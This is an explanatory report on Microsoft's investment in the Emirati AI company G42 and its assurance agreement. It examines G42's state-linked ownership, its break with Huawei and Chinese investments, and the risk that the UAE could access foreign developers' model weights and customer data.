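# The Microsoft–G42 partnership and AI developers' exposure to the Emirati state

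## What is G42, and what is host-state access?

G42 (Group 42 Holding Ltd) is an artificial-intelligence company founded in 2018 in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It runs data centres, sells cloud computing, trains AI models and owns businesses in health care, satellites, energy software and cybersecurity. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president.

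In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. G42 is now building Stargate UAE, a data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In the UAE, American AI developers therefore depend on a supplier whose chairman also oversees the country's national security. Does that make it easier for the Emirati state to access their models, their customers' data or their services? And would the safeguards that Washington and the companies have negotiated, mostly with China in mind, help prevent that?

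### The company and its owners

G42 is a holding company that does most of its work through subsidiaries. Soliman (2024), in *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology*, described a group that uses AI as the core of its work in many industries: AIQ makes software for oil and gas, M42 provides health care, and Bayanat (since merged into the satellite company Space42) analyses maps and imagery. G42 also helped to build Jais, a well-regarded Arabic-language model. Presight, a data-analytics subsidiary listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, had revenue of about 3 billion dirhams (roughly $825 million) in 2025.

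Core42 and Khazna are the G42 subsidiaries most relevant to foreign AI developers. Core42 sells cloud and computing services. G42 formed it in October 2023 by merging its own cloud business with Injazat, an IT services firm, and a research lab that it later split off. Khazna builds and runs data centres. It is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by four American scholars who toured the country in late 2024.

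Injazat and Khazna used to belong to the state. In 2020 Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign investment funds, transferred both to G42 in return for a minority stake, Khan reported in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, bought a minority stake for about $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft bought one in 2024.

The state telecoms company e& held 40% of Khazna until 2025, when it agreed to sell its stake for $2.2 billion. G42 keeps the majority, and Silver Lake and MGX hold minority stakes, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*.

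MGX is an investment company separate from G42. The Abu Dhabi government set it up in March 2024, with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners, and it aims to manage $100 billion of investments in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, so he chairs both the majority owner of Khazna and one of its minority owners.

Peng Xiao, G42's founder and group chief executive, gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. The board includes two Americans, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Silver Lake's co-chief executive Egon Durban, who each got a seat when his company invested. The Emirati directors come largely from government. When Silver Lake announced its investment, it listed among them the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chief executive of Mubadala.

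### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

Sheikh Tahnoon has been national security adviser since 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. He chairs G42, which supplies the computing, as well as MGX and International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate. CSIS put the sovereign wealth under his direction at a reported $1.5 trillion.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, one level down, also holds roles in both the government and G42. He runs a shareholder of G42 and sits on G42's board. As secretary general of Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology, he also helps set AI policy, and G42 is the main company that benefits from it. G42 quoted him as secretary general when it announced an American approval for chip exports, in a statement reprinted as AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

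Foreign developers have some protection when different people run a country's intelligence service and its data-centre companies. An intelligence service that wants a customer's files then has to serve the company with an order, pressure its management, or break in. The company has lawyers, other shareholders and a commercial reason to resist, and a regulator might object. Companies in such countries do comply with secret orders, so the separation doesn't guarantee that the files stay private, but it makes them harder to obtain and usually means that several people outside the intelligence service know about the request.

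Much of that friction is missing at G42. The national security adviser chairs the company's board, so a manager who refused his request would be refusing the chairman. He might not make a formal request, since a chairman can ask his own company how a building works, who has the keys and what runs inside it. Smith and Durban could object to anything that reached the board, but a board meets a few times a year and doesn't see technicians' daily work.

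Sheikh Tahnoon's official posts are public, but his ownership of G42 is much less clear. Presight AI, a G42 subsidiary, names Group 42 Holding Ltd, "a private company", as its parent and controlling party in its *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025*. The note on Presight's legal status names no owner above G42. Journalists go further, though their wording varies. The Associated Press described him as overseeing the firm in a story Fortune published as *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). By September 2026 Reuters was calling G42 "controlled by" him, without giving a percentage, in a story The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

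Presight's accounts define "control" in a technical sense. One party controls a company if it has power over the company, a stake in its returns, and the ability to use that power to change those returns. It doesn't need a majority of votes if a smaller holding gives it the practical ability to direct the business alone. Outsiders can't determine whether Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 under this definition because there is no published list of the company's shareholders and their votes.

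American export law doesn't class G42 as an arm of the state. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, listed G42 and Core42 separately from Emirati government agencies in its rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The approval for those agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors.

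The documents indicate that G42 is legally a private company, that the state owns part of it through Mubadala, and that a senior state official chairs it. The claim that Sheikh Tahnoon personally holds a controlling stake rests on press reports. The claim that G42 would hand over a foreign developer's secrets if he asked is an inference from his position, and ownership records can't establish it. The inference seems reasonable to plan around, and it doesn't depend much on his exact shareholding, because few Emirati managers would feel freer to refuse him if they learned he owned 20% rather than 60%.

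### What there is to reach, and how

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the training process adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage rules, and the developer can't switch the copy off.

Inference means running a trained model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. The chips that run the model need its weights in their memory, so a developer that serves customers from a building in Abu Dhabi has to put a copy of the weights there, however well it encrypts them in transit. Customer data passes through the same machines. It includes customers' questions, the documents they upload, the answers they get, and logs of who asked what and when.

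The host state is the country where a foreign company has a data centre or staff, here the UAE. Host-state access occurs when that state obtains, by any means, a developer's model weights, customer data or privileged use of its systems. The state might use the law, through a court order or decree, or apply pressure, for instance by hinting that a permit depends on cooperation. It might act secretly, by bribing a technician or tampering with a server. It might also use ownership, by asking people who work for a company it directs. A developer would normally know about a court order served on it, but might never learn of a request made inside the company that rents it data-centre space.

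"Privileged use" does not include a state company buying a product on ordinary terms, because the Emirati state is also a large and legitimate customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, reported in November that Abu Dhabi's state oil company had signed a multi-year contract with OpenAI and G42 for OpenAI's Frontier agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Such a purchase would become host-state access if the state got something other customers can't have, such as a version with fewer safety restrictions, priority use of the chips in a crisis, or the ability to see other users' traffic.

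The same caution applies to data. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE, once finished, will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Much of the data passing through it would then be the government's own information, which the government already has. Access by the state would expose everyone else: private firms, foreign companies with offices in the Gulf, and residents who tell a chatbot things they would not tell an official.

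G42 is an operating partner, a local company that builds, owns, runs or resells part of the infrastructure that a foreign developer depends on. It owns most of Khazna, sells computing through Core42, and joined OpenAI in supplying the oil company. The oil company is also G42's business partner, because Presight owns 51% of AIQ and the oil company owns the rest.

### Leakage to China and access by the UAE

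Most of the public argument about G42 has been about China, and specifically the fear that American technology sent to the UAE will end up there. Soliman traced American officials' concern to G42's partnerships with Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, and BGI, the genetics company, and to its investments in Chinese firms. The CSIS scholars also focused on whether Washington could believe Emirati promises to keep Chinese companies out of AI.

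This could happen in several ways, of which smuggling chips is the crudest. The CSIS scholars pointed out that customers can use AI chips remotely, so a Chinese company could have the computing power while the chips stay in Abu Dhabi. They also warned that keeping model weights abroad raises the risk of theft, particularly where security is poor. American regulators use the term "diversion" for passing controlled chips, or the use of them, to anyone the rules exclude, and they are still tightening the rules against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

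Access by the UAE is a different problem, because nothing has to leave the country. Even if G42 scrapped all its Huawei equipment, screened every customer and accounted for every chip, the Emirati state could ask it for a copy of something just as easily as before.

Export controls do little about host-state access, and current evidence suggests BIS doesn't intend them to. Under its July 2026 rule, Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. The US therefore treats the host state as a trusted customer for chip exports. Permission to buy chips doesn't give the state a right to OpenAI's weights, but an inspector looking for Chinese users has no reason to report Emirati ones.

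The main safeguard against Chinese access at G42's sites is the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of controls on who may enter, who may buy computing time and what gets monitored. G42 designed it, with American approval. Having G42 watch for Chinese customers may work well, but the same arrangement would rely on G42 to report itself if a request came from its own chairman.

Leakage to China and access by the Emirati state are overlapping problems. If the Emirati state took model weights, China could then get them by trade or a second theft, so anyone worried about China has some reason to worry about Emirati access too. Some protections, such as encryption that shuts out the data centre's own technicians, would help with both. But preventing leakage to China also makes Emirati access matter more, because the more convincingly G42 breaks with its Chinese partners, the more chips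 Washington lets it have, and the more American models and data there are in Abu Dhabi for the host state to reach. The amount of both is about to grow. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings of the campus that includes Stargate UAE were complete.

### Timeline

- November–December 2023: American officials' warnings about G42's Chinese ties reach the press. Peng Xiao says of China and the United States, "We cannot work with both sides."
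- January–February 2024: A US congressional committee asks for export controls on G42. G42's investment arm says that it has sold all its holdings in China.
- March 2024: Abu Dhabi launches MGX.
- April 2024: Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies sign an assurance agreement drawn up in consultation with both governments.
- May 2025: The American and Emirati governments agree to cooperate on AI. G42, OpenAI, Oracle and other partners announce Stargate UAE.
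- November 2025: The US Commerce Department authorises exports to G42 equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.
- March 2026: Iranian attacks damage two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Emirati officials begin to rethink the layout of the AI campus.
- July 2026: BIS lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise.
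- November 2026: BIS extends its licence rules to chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely.
- December 2026: The first two buildings of the UAE–US AI Campus, with 200 megawatts of capacity, are complete.

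## How did G42 break with its Chinese suppliers, and how complete was the break?

In mid-2023 G42's data centres still ran partly on Chinese equipment, and the company owned shares in Chinese technology firms through a fund based in Shanghai. By the end of that year it had promised Washington that it would give up both. By most accounts it got rid of the equipment. It is less clear whether it gave up the investments. Five months after G42 said it had sold them, the fund that had held them turned up at another company in Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire.

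### The ties to Huawei, BGI and ByteDance

Huawei supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre hardware, as Confino explained in *'We cannot work with both sides'* (2023). It mattered more than the other Chinese suppliers because its equipment was inside the buildings. Huawei engineers also moved freely through Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technology sites while designing large AI training centres, according to Wired's profile of Sheikh Tahnoon, *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*. An engineer with that access could copy files, or learn the network well enough to help someone else break in later. Huawei denies that its equipment exposes customers to Chinese spying.

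G42's work with BGI also raised worries about genetic data. The two companies distributed Covid-19 tests together in 2020, and the Emirati government donated tens of thousands of the tests to Nevada. American officials warned the state not to use them because they feared the Chinese government might use them to collect Americans' genetic information. The New York Times investigation *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023) reported this and also described G42's partnership with Sinopharm, a Chinese state drug company whose vaccine G42 tested and agreed to produce in Abu Dhabi.

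The investments went through 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund. G42 set it up in 2022 with an offshoot of ADQ, a sovereign wealth fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. 42XFund bought more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, at a $220 billion valuation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE's AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023). That is roughly 0.05% of ByteDance, too little to give either company much influence over the other. The shares gave G42 some financial reason to stay on good terms with China, but owning them didn't expose chips or model weights, so the servers were a much bigger problem for an American developer.

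### American pressure in 2023

In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, privately told Sheikh Tahnoon that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. When the sheikh visited the United States in June, American officials gave him a list of demands that included an independent audit of G42, and he accepted them. The Wall Street Journal revealed these details only in July 2026, in an investigation summarised in Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American...*. In August 2023 the US restricted exports to the Middle East of Nvidia's AI chips, which G42 needed. According to Wired, companies that used Huawei equipment had no chance of getting them.

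The dispute became public on 27 November 2023, when Mazzetti and Wong published their investigation. They had spoken to American officials and business executives, some of them anonymously, and a dozen people described the administration's talks with the Emiratis. The CIA and other agencies had warned that G42 could be a conduit for passing advanced American technology, and the genetic data of millions of people, to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. American officials had raised the prospect of sanctions. The intelligence stayed classified, so the investigation revealed much less about G42's conduct than about the agencies' fears.

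Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, told the newspaper that the company had been talking to Microsoft since late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure, and was already leaving a "legacy technology supplier". Xiao responded at a conference in Abu Dhabi two days after the story appeared. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, quoted him as saying he hadn't finished reading it. Xiao said G42 kept its American partners' data safe, but conceded it lost that kind of control once data or models reached its customers.

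G42 also said that since 2022 it had followed a strategy "not to engage with Chinese companies". That is hard to reconcile with its record. In March 2023, the same month news of the ByteDance purchase came out, 42XFund took part in a $300 million funding round for JD Industrials, a unit of the Chinese retailer JD.com. G42 may have meant only its suppliers and technical partners, but it still had Huawei equipment in place at the end of 2023.

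In December 2023 Xiao announced that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware because it could not work with both sides. He presented the decision as commercial and added that the Chinese partners weren't leaders in AI. The following April, *G42 Made Secret Pact with US to Divest from China* (Bartenstein, Hawkins et al., 2024) reported that G42 had already reached an understanding with BIS that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. One source said that G42 was assured in return that it would keep its access to American AI technology, including Nvidia's chips. A G42 spokesman denied that American officials had threatened sanctions.

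Xiao and G42's general counsel took part in those negotiations, as did the UAE's ambassador to Washington and its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon. Officials like these don't usually get involved when a company changes its server supplier, so the Biden administration evidently thought it had to settle G42's purchasing with the Emirati state.

Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted tougher action. In the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), sent on 3 January, he asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider G42 for the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters can't supply with controlled goods without a licence. He also named 13 subsidiaries and affiliates, and asked her to explain by 2 February why she had left off any of them.

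Gallagher's most concrete argument was that Huawei, which couldn't buy the best American chips, might rent time on G42's through the cloud. He also accused Xiao of running a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that materially supported China's military. He based that accusation on documents his committee had reviewed. Other parts of the letter relied on press reports, including the Times investigation. G42 "categorically" denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry. Commerce did not blacklist the company. State Department officials, among others, had warned that doing so would be catastrophic for relations with the UAE, according to Bartenstein and colleagues.

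### Removing the equipment

G42 took some time to replace the hardware. When Microsoft announced its investment in April 2024, G42's spokesman said only that the company was "in the process of making that transition in a verifiable way". It eventually removed $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, according to Nasha Niva's summary of the Journal's investigation. Wired reported that Chinese nationals also began to leave Abu Dhabi's technology sector.

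The CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted with American technology. He gradually became the channel through which the Emiratis learned what Washington wanted fixed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, another summary of the Journal's story. When American intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared.

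This was a practical way to get servers removed, and it also means that some of Xiao's early assurances were wrong. But it was a poor way to measure how complete the break was, because G42 learned something about what American intelligence could see each time Gannon passed on a finding. A company that wanted to keep a Chinese connection could have used the same hints to hide it better, and Washington might not have been able to tell the difference. An independent audit would reduce this problem, particularly if the auditors kept their methods secret. Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, but the accounts of the Journal's investigation don't include any auditor's findings.

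Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said in June 2024 that the effort to work with Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei" was generally a positive development. He said the US wants "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it has a large military or economic presence, so it has an interest in getting Huawei out (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). The removal of Huawei's equipment was among the concessions the administration wanted before Microsoft could invest, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls.

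Chhabra judged the UAE by whose equipment it used. That standard is sensible for a government worried about Chinese spying, and G42 did well by it. Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would cut its Chinese ties entirely.

### Selling the shares to whom?

42XFund told the Financial Times in February 2024 that it had "divested from all its investments in China" (*Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*). Two people with knowledge of the matter said this included the ByteDance shares. The fund didn't comment on individual deals, and the newspaper named no buyer. Days later Xiao repeated the claim in Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024): "All of our China investments that were previously made are already divested." He said G42 therefore no longer needed offices in China either. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance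 Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

In July 2024, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund, which they said had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com (*Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund*, 2024). If the fund had sold everything in February, it shouldn't have had Chinese stakes for Lunate to manage in July. G42 may have counted handing over the fund as selling its contents, or the February sale may have been incomplete. G42 referred Bloomberg's questions to the fund, whose representatives didn't respond.

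Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, the conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company, and Bloomberg described Royal Group as G42's parent company. Whatever his exact stake in G42, nobody seems to dispute that he is in charge of both parties to the transfer, G42 and Lunate.

Whether this counts as a divestment depends on the purpose of divesting. G42's managers no longer run a Chinese portfolio and have less reason to keep people in Shanghai, which probably weakens Chinese influence on the company's daily business. But Gallagher objected to any investment in China because he thought the money supported the Communist Party and its military, and moving a fund between two Abu Dhabi companies does not address that objection. Nor does it address concerns about the chairman's own interests, since he oversees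 the same assets as before.

G42 may still have kept its promise. Bloomberg couldn't establish exactly what the company had agreed to do with its Chinese assets, and an agreement that only barred G42 itself from owning them would allow the transfer. Three days after the story appeared, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) announced that its new chairman, John Moolenaar, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had asked the administration for a classified briefing on G42. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee later wrote in *American National Security For Sale*, a report attacking the Trump family's business with the Emirates, that the reporting on the transfer suggested an attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing. Bloomberg's sources questioned whether the transfer fitted American aims, but they didn't say that anyone had meant to deceive.

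Washington has since become more relaxed about this kind of investment, at least in TikTok's case. In January 2026 MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, acquired 15% of TikTok's American business when ByteDance divested it under American law. That is a much larger share than G42 ever had in ByteDance.

The Lunate transfer matters more for what it suggests about G42's other promises than for the ByteDance shares themselves. G42 told reporters that its Chinese investments were gone, but this was either wrong or true only in a narrow sense that outsiders couldn't have guessed. An assurance from G42 may not cover Sheikh Tahnoon's other businesses.

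### The missile allegation

In October 2025 the Financial Times published a more serious allegation than any in the 2023 coverage. *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025) cited six people familiar with the intelligence and reported that American spy agencies obtained intelligence in 2022 that the UAE had given Huawei technology. G42 allegedly made the transfer, and the agencies believed China then used the technology to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

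Fewer people supported the details. Two said the technology went to Huawei. One of them and a third person identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17, which Chinese fighters carry for long-range combat. Two people said the technology involved software to optimise the missiles' flight, but its exact nature remained unclear.

All six sources described the same body of intelligence, so their number is good evidence that the agencies had it but weaker evidence that it was correct. The intelligence concerned many American officials, though a few were more cautious. Officials disagreed about whether G42 knew that the technology would help the Chinese military, and Sevastopulo could not establish whether it knew. He found no evidence that the transfer broke any law.

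G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and said the idea of it leaking technology to Huawei, then its supplier, was "factually baseless". Huawei said the claim was "entirely untrue".

Some later accounts make the story sound more certain than it was. The Senate Banking Democrats wrote that intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing American technology, but Sevastopulo did not report that the technology was American. Its origin matters because American export law can restrict what a foreign company does with American technology, but has much less control over software the company wrote itself. FDD, which wanted Washington to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, still described G42's involvement as unconfirmed.

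The alleged transfer came before the break, so it isn't evidence that G42 broke its promises. It does help explain why Washington pushed so hard in 2023. The intelligence set off a fierce debate in the Biden administration over whether to cooperate more with the UAE on AI if the Emiratis agreed to stop working with China.

If the intelligence was right, it also shows that removing Huawei's equipment can't prevent every transfer of technology. The fear about Huawei's servers was that China might take something from G42's data centres without permission. In this case G42 would have handed the technology over itself, and a company can send software to Huawei without using any Huawei servers. Ending the partnership removes the ordinary business contacts through which such a transfer might happen, but G42 could still choose to make one.

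### What the break did about Emirati access

With Huawei's equipment and engineers gone, China has lost its most obvious route into G42's data centres. Chinese intelligence would now need another route, such as a bribed technician or a customer who hides their origin. American export rules try to address some of these routes.

The break did not change the Emirati state's own access, because G42 still owns the data centres and employs the people who run them. The way the break came about gives some reason to worry more about that access. American officials took their demands to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, and he accepted them for the company, which has outside shareholders. He agreed that G42 would undergo an audit and replace its main hardware supplier, and it then did much of what he had agreed to. None of the reporting on the break describes him asking G42 for a foreign customer's data,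 but if he could have $150 million of servers removed from its data centres, he could probably also have a customer's data copied.

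## What did Microsoft buy, and what does the assurance agreement bind G42 to do?

In April 2024, four months after G42 promised to phase out Huawei's hardware, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft also got a seat on G42's board and a large customer for Azure, its cloud computing service. As part of the deal, the two companies signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a contract that sets out how G42 has to protect American technology. Despite the agreement's name, neither government is a party to it.

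### What each side got

Microsoft announced that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board and that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure. In return, G42 could sell Microsoft services that run on powerful AI chips. It also got access to computing power in Microsoft's data centre in the UAE, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. That was valuable because nobody could sell such chips in the country without an American export licence.

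Axios pointed out in *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) that much of the $1.5 billion was due to return to Microsoft as G42 paid its Azure bills. The stake therefore effectively cost Microsoft less than $1.5 billion, and the cloud business may be worth more to it than the shares.

The companies also planned to sell together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and to support a $1 billion fund to train developers. They announced a joint project in Kenya the next month, and Microsoft executives mentioned Turkey and Egypt as later possibilities.

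The Biden administration did much to arrange the deal. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements for this and other partnerships. In GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*, Alexis Serfaty, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said there was "no question" that the investment was meant to keep Chinese investment out of the region's AI. He said the closest parallel he could think of was the first Trump administration's plan to give Oracle a stake in TikTok.

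Azure now holds some of the UAE's most sensitive data, and Microsoft often serves customers there through G42 companies. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest bank, agreed to move to Azure using software from Core42, a G42 company, that is supposed to keep data compliant with Emirati rules. M42, G42's health company, helps researchers analyse anonymised data from the Emirati Genome Program on a platform that runs on Azure. The programme had sequenced more than 500,000 genomes by the time of the deal.

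In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi government signed a multi-year contract with Microsoft and Core42 for a "sovereign cloud", a system designed to keep government data under local control. Sheikh Tahnoon attended as a senior official of the government buying the system. The announcement by Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) gave his titles as deputy ruler and chairman of the emirate's AI council. He also chairs G42, Core42's parent company.

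### Microsoft's spending and chips

By November 2025 Microsoft put its total commitment to the UAE for 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, about ten times the $1.5 billion it paid for its G42 stake. It expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion by the end of 2025, including the G42 stake and more than $4.6 billion on AI and cloud data centres. It planned to spend another $7.9 billion by the end of 2029, including more than $5.5 billion on infrastructure. Data centres account for about two-thirds of the total.

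Microsoft counts the chips in these buildings in equivalents of the A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. It accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more, which would nearly quadruple Microsoft's computing power in the country. The new chips are Nvidia's much faster GB300s, so the number of physical chips is well below 60,400.

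Microsoft said it was using these chips to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as its own and open-source models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most valuable weights secret. If their models run on chips in the UAE, as Microsoft's wording implies, copies of those models' weights are there too. Neither developer needs a contract with G42 for this to happen, because Microsoft is their supplier. Khazna, a G42 company, is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE.

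Microsoft plans to keep investing in the Gulf despite the war with Iran. In September 2026 Smith told Reuters that the company would invest more than $10 billion across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. He said it was adding to its pre-war plans and strengthening its partnership with G42, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). He wouldn't break the figure down by country, partly for security reasons, so it isn't clear how much of it overlaps with the $7.9 billion already planned for the UAE. Warner (2026) calls the sum "a drop in the bucket" of global AI spending in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*. The investment still matters for the assurance agreement, because Microsoft has to enforce the agreement in a country where it owns billions of dollars of equipment that it can't easily move.

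### What the agreement covers

Microsoft and G42 haven't published the agreement, though Microsoft has listed the subjects it covers. The New York Times reported some specific terms in April 2024, and Reuters reported others in May, in a story that Free Malaysia Today published as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. Reuters got most of the terms it reported from Microsoft executives, which means much of what outsiders know comes from one of the two parties.

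| Subject | What G42 has to do, as far as is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and physical security | Meet or exceed American standards | Microsoft |
| Export controls and technology transfer | Meet or exceed American standards, and comply with American rules as they change | Microsoft; Free Malaysia Today |
| Data protection | Meet or exceed American standards | Microsoft |
| Responsible AI | Meet or exceed American standards | Microsoft |
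| Customer checks | Find out who is using Microsoft's technology | Microsoft; Free Malaysia Today |
| Chinese companies | Stop them from using the technology to train AI models | Free Malaysia Today |
| Chinese equipment | Stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment | The New York Times |
| Other governments and militaries | Get permission before sharing technology with them | The New York Times |
| Surveillance | Not use the technology for it | The New York Times |
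| Audits | Let Microsoft audit how G42 uses its technology | The New York Times |

The reporters attributed the terms they described to "the deal" or "the accord", so some of the terms may be in a commercial contract separate from the assurance agreement. The exact wording could also change what several of the terms mean.

The security standards probably help protect against outsiders. A good standard also limits what a company's own technicians can do, but G42 itself would apply those limits to its technicians. The data protection standard may offer even less protection against the host state, because such rules usually let a company hand over personal data when the law requires it. G42 could obey an Emirati court order and still comply with the standard.

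The promise on responsible AI is the vaguest. In February 2025 the two companies and an Abu Dhabi university set up a foundation to research responsible AI and develop standards for it. Microsoft hasn't described any power for the foundation to inspect or punish G42.

The customer checks went further than American law required at the time, since regulators had proposed a similar rule but hadn't enacted it. The checks are aimed at Chinese users who use another company's name to hide their identity. The bar on Chinese firms seems narrow. Reuters reported that it stops them from training models with Microsoft's technology, but didn't mention any bar on their using a model that someone else had trained.

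Two of the terms concern the Emirati state more directly. G42 needs permission before it shares technology with "other governments or militaries", in the Times's paraphrase. If the contract also says "other", this term may cover Egypt or China but not the UAE's own government, which was already a G42 customer. The ban on surveillance, as reported, has no such gap, and it is the agreement's best protection for people in the UAE who use these services. It would forbid G42 to build a system on Azure to monitor residents. It's less clear that it would cover an official's request to Core42 for a copy of one customer's files, because copying files doesn't require Microsoft's AI.

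### A contract between two companies

Microsoft calls the assurance agreement a "binding framework between two private companies", drawn up in close consultation with both governments. Each company gives security assurances to its home government, but Washington and Abu Dhabi didn't sign an accord of their own alongside it. Unlike a treaty, the agreement doesn't make either state answerable to the other for a breach. Raimondo said only that American officials had been "extensively briefed" and were comfortable with it.

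The Emirati state therefore didn't promise to leave Microsoft's technology alone. If an agency ordered G42 to hand over a customer's data, G42 would be in breach of the agreement, but the agency wouldn't be, because it isn't a party. Only Microsoft is known to have a right to penalise G42. The Abu Dhabi government has publicly approved of Microsoft's compliance work, but that approval doesn't commit it to anything. The Abu Dhabi Media Office noted in *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans to invest* that the company had worked closely with both governments on cybersecurity and export controls.

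Washington can put pressure on G42, mainly through chip exports, but its hold over the rest of the deal was loose. Smith told Reuters that the provisions for Raimondo's approval were "informal", and that one knew "pretty clearly" whether she approved or rejected something. An informal understanding with a secretary is much weaker once she leaves office, and Raimondo left in January 2025.

Microsoft also seems unsure how private G42 is. Its November 2025 post describes an agreement between private companies but calls G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company". The second description fits G42's role in the country better, and it makes the agreement look weaker, because the contract can restrain the Emirati state only if G42 is independent enough to refuse the state's requests.

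### The second phase, and Congress's objections

Microsoft and G42 planned a two-phase deal. In the first phase, G42 would use and sell services that Microsoft controlled. Raimondo said the agreement did not authorise the transfer of AI models or the chips needed to develop them. The second phase could include exporting chips and model weights. Smith said in May 2024 that this phase had no firm timeline, and that the companies still had to work out how to protect the weights, which they couldn't yet encrypt while a model was running.

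Exporting the chips would need a licence, but no American regulation at the time restricted the export of AI models, which were the most valuable part of the second phase.

Some Republicans in Congress were alarmed. Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May that Congress still hadn't received a comprehensive briefing. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar wrote to Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, to request a classified briefing on G42. They understood that negotiations on the second phase had begun, and said it would need "significantly more robust" protections than the first (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They also asked to see an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before G42 received any technology, services or research.

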